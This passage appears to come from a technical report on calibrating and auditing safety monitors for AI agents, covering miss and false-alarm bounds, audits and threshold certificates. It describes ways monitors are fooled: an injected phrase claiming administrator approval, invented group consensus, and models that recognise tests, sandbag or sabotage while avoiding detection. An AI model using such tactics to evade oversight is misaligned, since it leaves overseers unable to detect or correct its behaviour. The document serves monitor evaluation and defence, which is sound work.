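The score margin is more flexible than Ray's correction when the operator can establish it. In the table's example, a score drop of 1 raises the miss rate by up to 38 points at the worst threshold. That is far more than any reasonable limit, so Ray's correction would fail. Lowering the threshold by 1 brings the miss rate back within the limit, with 9.2% false alarms. Ray's correction fails here because *η* covers the worst threshold, which may be one the operator would never use.

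Both margins need an upper bound that holds for every permitted disguise, but testing disguises gives only a lower bound. Ray added one 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language-model monitors. The test used only 35 violations, but if the true increases are close to these, *η* would exceed any ordinary limit on misses for those monitors, and a better attack could only increase it.

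Even without an adversary, a threshold that limits misses can block too many harmless requests to be practical. When Ray calibrated one monitor, Gemma-2-9B, for a 10% limit on misses, it blocked 78% of harmless requests. With a 5% limit, all 23 monitors in that test blocked everything. The sample size alone explains this result, because a 5% limit needs at least 19 violations and each half of the 35 in the test had at most 18.

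### When other agents vouch for a wrong answer

A language-model monitor often reads text that the monitored agent or its collaborators wrote, which lets them influence its scores without changing the action under review. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured a similar effect on models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated four open models on answers the models gave alone, so that the prediction sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer.

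Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other participants disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer, coverage rose slightly above its target. The questions were the same throughout, so this is a score-mechanism shift, and anyone who can write to the conversation can cause it.

An attacker can also concentrate the damage in a small share of cases. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor and attacked only the tenth of the questions on which it was least confident. The attacker could identify these without knowing the answers by first asking the questions normally. Coverage in that tenth fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, whereas attacking a random tenth lowered coverage on those questions by 14.3 points. The targeted attack lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0% because it affected just a tenth of the questions, and an operator who watches only the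 average could mistake that for a minor fault.

Importance weighting doesn't help, because the questions have the same distribution as before, so every weight is 1. Treating the conversation as part of the input doesn't help either, since the attacker chooses the conversation and can change it after the operator has estimated the weights. Giving each model its own threshold raised coverage under pressure from 34% to 61% for Qwen-7B, the worst model, but coverage for three of the four models stayed well below 90%.

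Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage for this particular kind of pressure, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. If the system may act alone only when the set contains a single answer, it could do so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal calibration and no pressure.

Before choosing a model, an operator can measure how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure. In Hu and Su's tests, this rate was better than the models' accuracy or confidence when answering alone at predicting which models would lose the most coverage. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident when answering alone and among the worst under pressure.

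### When the model recognises the test

Developers often have to use staged misbehaviour to calibrate a limit on a monitor's misses. If the model can tell that a situation is staged, it may behave differently there than in real use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

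If a model recognises tests, its misbehaviour can look rarer than it is. Suppose a model cheats on 8% of real tasks, but recognises three quarters of tests and never cheats on those. It then cheats on only 2% of tests. If the monitor misses 20% of cheating, an operator relying on the test results would expect undetected cheating in 0.4% of real tasks, but the actual rate would be 1.6%.

It can also distort the miss rate. The cheating that developers collect comes mostly from tests the model failed to recognise, and a model may be less careful in those situations than in others. Let *m* be the miss rate on the collected examples and *u* the share of real misbehaviour that is of a kind the model never displays in tests. If the remaining misbehaviour resembles the examples, the miss rate in deployment can be as high as

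(1 − *u*) × *m* + *u*

If the miss rate in tests, *m*, is 2% and *u* is 10%, the miss rate in deployment could be 11.8%. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate of *m* more precise but would not help estimate *u*.

More realistic tests, with tool responses and data that don't contradict each other, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The operator still has to label cases from real use, including some that raised no alarm, to find out what the tests miss. Harmless calibration cases are easier to get right because the operator can take them directly from real traffic, where the model has no test to recognise.

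## Auditing the threshold and stating what is certified

The most direct way to check a threshold is to have people label a random sample of transcripts from live traffic. The sample comes from deployment, so the operator doesn't have to assume that deployment resembles calibration.

In Lou and Luo's bound, the error rate in deployment can exceed its limit for three reasons: errors in the importance weights, a change in how inputs relate to labels, and sampling error. With a random labelled sample of deployment traffic, only the sampling error remains, and it shrinks as reviewers label more cases.

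The audit still depends on random selection, so every transcript needs a known chance of entering the sample. Privacy agreements can prevent this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions zero-data-retention commitments, and an auditor can't sample transcripts that weren't kept. The labels also have to be correct. An audit of October's traffic measures October's error rates, and using them for November assumes that the traffic didn't change in any important way.

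A small audit is enough to check false alarms, but misses are much harder to audit. In the running example, about 10 in 1,000 harmless transcripts raised an alarm before the move to coding, and about 44 in 1,000 afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 would easily reveal that difference.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers read *n* random transcripts that raised no alarm and find no misbehaviour. If a share *p* of such transcripts contained misbehaviour, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

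(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

The 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean reviews is useless if misbehaviour is rarer than that. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts (0.01%) contains misbehaviour, the bound is ten times the total rate of misbehaviour, so even a monitor that misses everything would satisfy it. With the monitor switched off, an audit of 3,000 random transcripts would still find no misbehaviour 74% of the time.

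To show that the miss rate is below 20%, the operator would have to show that missed misbehaviour makes up less than 0.002% of traffic. That takes about 150,000 reviews that find no misbehaviour, or 12,500 hours at five minutes each. The operator would also need to know the prevalence of misbehaviour to convert that share of traffic into a miss rate.

The same audit is informative when misbehaviour is common. For an agent that cheats in 8% of its runs, 3,000 clean reviews would put an upper bound of about 1.3% on the monitor's miss rate.

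### Reading more transcripts near the threshold

If the monitor ranks cases reasonably well, many of the misses will have scores just below the threshold. Reviewers can find more of them by reading a larger share of the transcripts in that range. The operator then has to give each reviewed case a weight, equal to the number of transcripts in its range divided by the number reviewed there:

estimated misses = *N*₁*x*₁/*n*₁ + *N*₂*x*₂/*n*₂ + …

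Here *N* is the number of transcripts in a score range, *n* is the number reviewers read, and *x* is the number of misses they found.

Suppose a monitor handles a million transcripts and flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read 3,000 of the 990,000 transcripts without alarms, mostly from the 10,000 of those with the highest scores.

| Score range | Transcripts | Reviewed | Misses found | Weight of each case | Estimated misses |
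|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All lower scores | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 0 |

Without the weights, the operator would apply the rate of four misses in 3,000 reviews to all silent transcripts and estimate 1,320 misses, 66 times too many. If there are 20 misses, reviewing 3,000 silent transcripts chosen uniformly at random would have only a 6% chance of finding any.

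The estimate of zero for the lower range is very uncertain. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean reviews are compatible with up to about 2,900 misses there, and finding one would raise the estimate by 980. Sampling more heavily near the threshold is therefore a good way to find out whether a slightly lower threshold would catch more, but it provides little information about well-disguised misbehaviour, which scores like ordinary work.

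The operator should fix the number of reviews in each range before seeing any labels, and must give every range a nonzero chance of selection. Skipping the lowest scores to save time would leave any misses there out of the estimate.

### Planting known misbehaviour

Auditors can study misses with fewer reviews by planting misbehaviour in the traffic and counting how much of it raises an alarm. The number of reviews then doesn't depend on how rare real misbehaviour is. If 299 independent planted cases all raise an alarm, the miss rate on cases of that kind is at most 1% with 95% confidence. But applying this result to real misbehaviour requires assuming that the monitor scores it like the planted cases.

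To make planted cases realistic, OpenAI's researchers start one test from its employees' unfinished coding sessions and rebuild the workspace in isolation. They tell the model to finish the coding task while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, then remove the sabotage instruction from the transcript before the monitor reads it. The setting is close to real work, but the model is still following instructions. A model that misbehaved on its own initiative might choose a different method or hide its actions better.

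Detection also depends heavily on which kind of misbehavior the testers plant. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to attack a decoy storage system, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told it to underperform deliberately on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of the cases. On a software-engineering test, the same layer caught less than half, and only 2.1% when the instructions also told the model to avoid detection. An average over these cases would depend mostly on how many of each kind the testers included.

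Easy test cases can make a poor monitor look perfect. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that PromptGuard 2, a small classifier for detecting prompt attacks, flagged all three explicit jailbreak phrases included as a check but none of 19 bundles of files containing attacks. An operator who had planted only the phrases would have recorded 100% detection. If the 19 bundles are independent examples of their kind, the true detection rate on such bundles is at most 14.6% with 95% confidence.

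The test may understate what the classifier can do, because the software joined the files in each bundle and cut the text after 512 tokens, which may have removed some of the attacks. But a deployed monitor with the same cut-off would miss those attacks too, and the three short phrases could not have revealed the problem.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers overlook some misbehaviour, which makes a clean audit weaker evidence. If they recognise a share *s* of the misbehaviour they read, the rule of three becomes

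*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

With 3,000 clean reviews and reviewers who recognise 70% of misbehaviour (*s* = 0.7), the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. The operator can estimate *s* by adding planted cases to the reviewers' queue without identifying them. This again assumes that planted misbehaviour is about as hard to recognise as real misbehaviour.

The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless transcript as misbehaviour, does more damage when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of the 990,000 silent transcripts contain misbehaviour and reviewers mislabel one harmless transcript in 1,000. In 3,000 random reviews they would report about three misses, almost certainly all mistaken. Scaling up to all the silent transcripts gives an estimate of about 990 misses, when the true number is 20.

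A second reviewer can correct most of this with little work by checking the three reported misses. Finding what the first reviewer overlooked takes more work, because someone has to reread a random sample of the transcripts that the first reviewer passed.

Labelling mistakes have less effect on the false-alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms as genuine, a false-alarm rate of 1% appears as 0.95%.

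Labelling problems also occur in developers' own tests. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a monitor can tell if an agent obtained the confirmation it needed before acting. When researchers reread the monitor's apparent misses, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance over which file operation required confirmation. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors on their jailbreak data.

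### What a certificate should state

An error rate means little to someone who doesn't know which monitor, model and traffic it describes. Gao proposes that researchers fix eight things before testing a monitor:

- what it is supposed to predict
- what information is available at that moment
- which cases are too closely related to appear in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads the score
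- what counts as one case
- which simpler monitor it has to beat
- how the threshold is calibrated
- what the monitor costs to run and to act on

Gao then allows only the strongest claim that the evidence supports. No monitor reached the top level, a valid alarm policy, in any of the study's four settings.

An operator needs a similar record for a threshold in daily use, with more attention to dates and versions. The table lists what the certificate should state, with invented entries for the running example. In this example, the operator has collected fresh harmless coding tasks after the move to coding and set a new threshold for that domain.

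| What to state | Certificate for coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Version 3.2, which reads requests, actions and their results |
| Monitored model | Coding agent, build of 12 October 2026 |
| Error and unit | A false alarm is one or more alarms in a harmless task |
| Calibration source and dates | Random live coding tasks, one per user, 2–15 November 2026; two reviewers judged each one harmless |
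| Independent cases | 999 harmless tasks |
| Threshold | 91.3, the fifth-highest score |
| Budget and confidence | At most 1% of harmless tasks raise an alarm, with 95% confidence |
| Results by domain | Coding: 4 alarms in 999 calibration tasks and 3 in 600 fresh tasks from other users, 16–22 November. Chat: separate threshold and certificate. Browsing: no certificate |
| Assumed shift | The mix of chat and coding may change. Harmless coding tasks keep the same distribution of scores |
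| Miss rate | Not certified. The monitor caught 32 of 40 planted acts of sabotage. Reviewers found no misbehaviour in 3,000 random coding tasks without an alarm |
| Events that end validity | A new version of the model or monitor; new tools or instructions for the agent; a weekly alarm rate above 1% on coding |
| Review dates | New random audit on 15 December 2026; certificate expires on 15 February 2027 |

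The monitor missed 8 of the 40 planted acts, or 20%, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for acts planted in the same way is 33%. Reviews of 3,000 coding tasks that raised no alarm found no misbehaviour, which limits missed misbehaviour to 0.1% of such tasks. Neither figure limits the miss rate on real misbehaviour, so the certificate reports both as test results rather than guarantees.

Under the certificate, the operator would expect a weekly alarm rate of about 0.5%. A rate above 1%, more than twice that, is reason enough to stop relying on the certificate until reviewers have labelled the new alarms. It doesn't prove that the false-alarm limit has failed, since some of the alarms may be genuine.

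The exact model version matters because a product name can cover more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI moved some ChatGPT users to a new version of "GPT-5.6 Sol", while its coding product Codex still ran the July version under the same name. A certificate that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show which version had been tested.

Operators who renew a certificate regularly should also say whether the stated confidence covers one certificate or the whole series.

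### What developers have published

Developers' documents from 2026 contain several of these items, though usually not together. The table shows published error figures for four systems.

| System | Harmless traffic | Harmful traffic | Source of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% of all queries refused | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | Live traffic; people paid to attack the system |
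| OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 | No rate beside the detection figures | 5.2% missed in biology, 19.4% in cybersecurity | Difficult cases from real traffic, investigators and synthetic data |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra | 4.7% of harmless biology requests refused | 17.1% of harmful biology requests not refused | Test by the outside evaluator SecureBio |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe for Gemini | 0.7% to 11.5% flagged, depending on the test set | 2.4% to 42.5% missed, depending on the test set | Nine test sets on cyber misuse |

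The Anthropic figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which compares classifiers at thresholds set so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Anthropic then ran the production version in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second, more compute-intensive classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%.

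That is a flag rate, which counts correct and mistaken refusals together. It still puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because false alarms can't outnumber alarms. If at least 99% of the traffic was harmless, the false-alarm rate that month was at most 0.05%/0.99, or just over 0.05%. An operator can calculate this limit without labelling anything, and it may be enough for a strict threshold.

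The attack figure can't serve as a miss rate in the same way. An attempt may fail because the model refuses or the attacker's method is poor, so the 198,000 attempts can't all be counted as tests of the threshold.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports detection rates by domain, which is more useful than a single figure for all domains because the monitor missed almost four times as large a share of harmful content in cybersecurity as in biology. But the company built the test from borderline and difficult cases, so the rates don't estimate what the monitor misses in live traffic. The rates also depend on whether prompts and outputs are scored separately or together. In biology, the monitor detected 87.7% of harmful prompts and 89.7% of harmful outputs, but 94.8% when they were scored together, presumably because a flag on either one counts as a detection.

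Publishing both kinds of error can change how a result looks. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, so part of the gain may come from a stricter boundary. The figures cover the whole system, including answers that a jury of models judged evasive, so they can't be attributed to a monitor's threshold alone.

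OpenAI describes the threshold of its separate monitor for misaligned behaviour only as "conservative", and says the monitor may still miss misbehaviour or act too late. The card says the monitor doesn't run on Chat Completions, an OpenAI programming interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through another interface, the Responses API, the monitor can't connect the steps into one task, so a false-alarm rate per task would not apply to those requests.

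Kramár and colleagues come closest to covering the list. They publish their rule for choosing the threshold, which counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a miss. They also report error rates for each test set, including high miss rates that a single average would have hidden. Their selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories.

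OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, which also supports ending a certificate when the model changes. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log that records corrections to published results, including health scores that OpenAI revised after finding a misconfigured test. A similar log would suit a threshold certificate if it also recorded each recalibration.

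Every error rate in the table is a single figure with no confidence bound or expiry date. Adding the number of independent cases would take developers little effort and would let outsiders calculate the bounds themselves.

Developers have a better reason to keep some other details private, which is that they could help attackers. OpenAI says its published account of safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains such details. The exact threshold and examples of missed attacks plausibly belong in that category, but counts of false alarms on harmless traffic mostly don't, since they reveal little about how to get a harmful request past the monitor.
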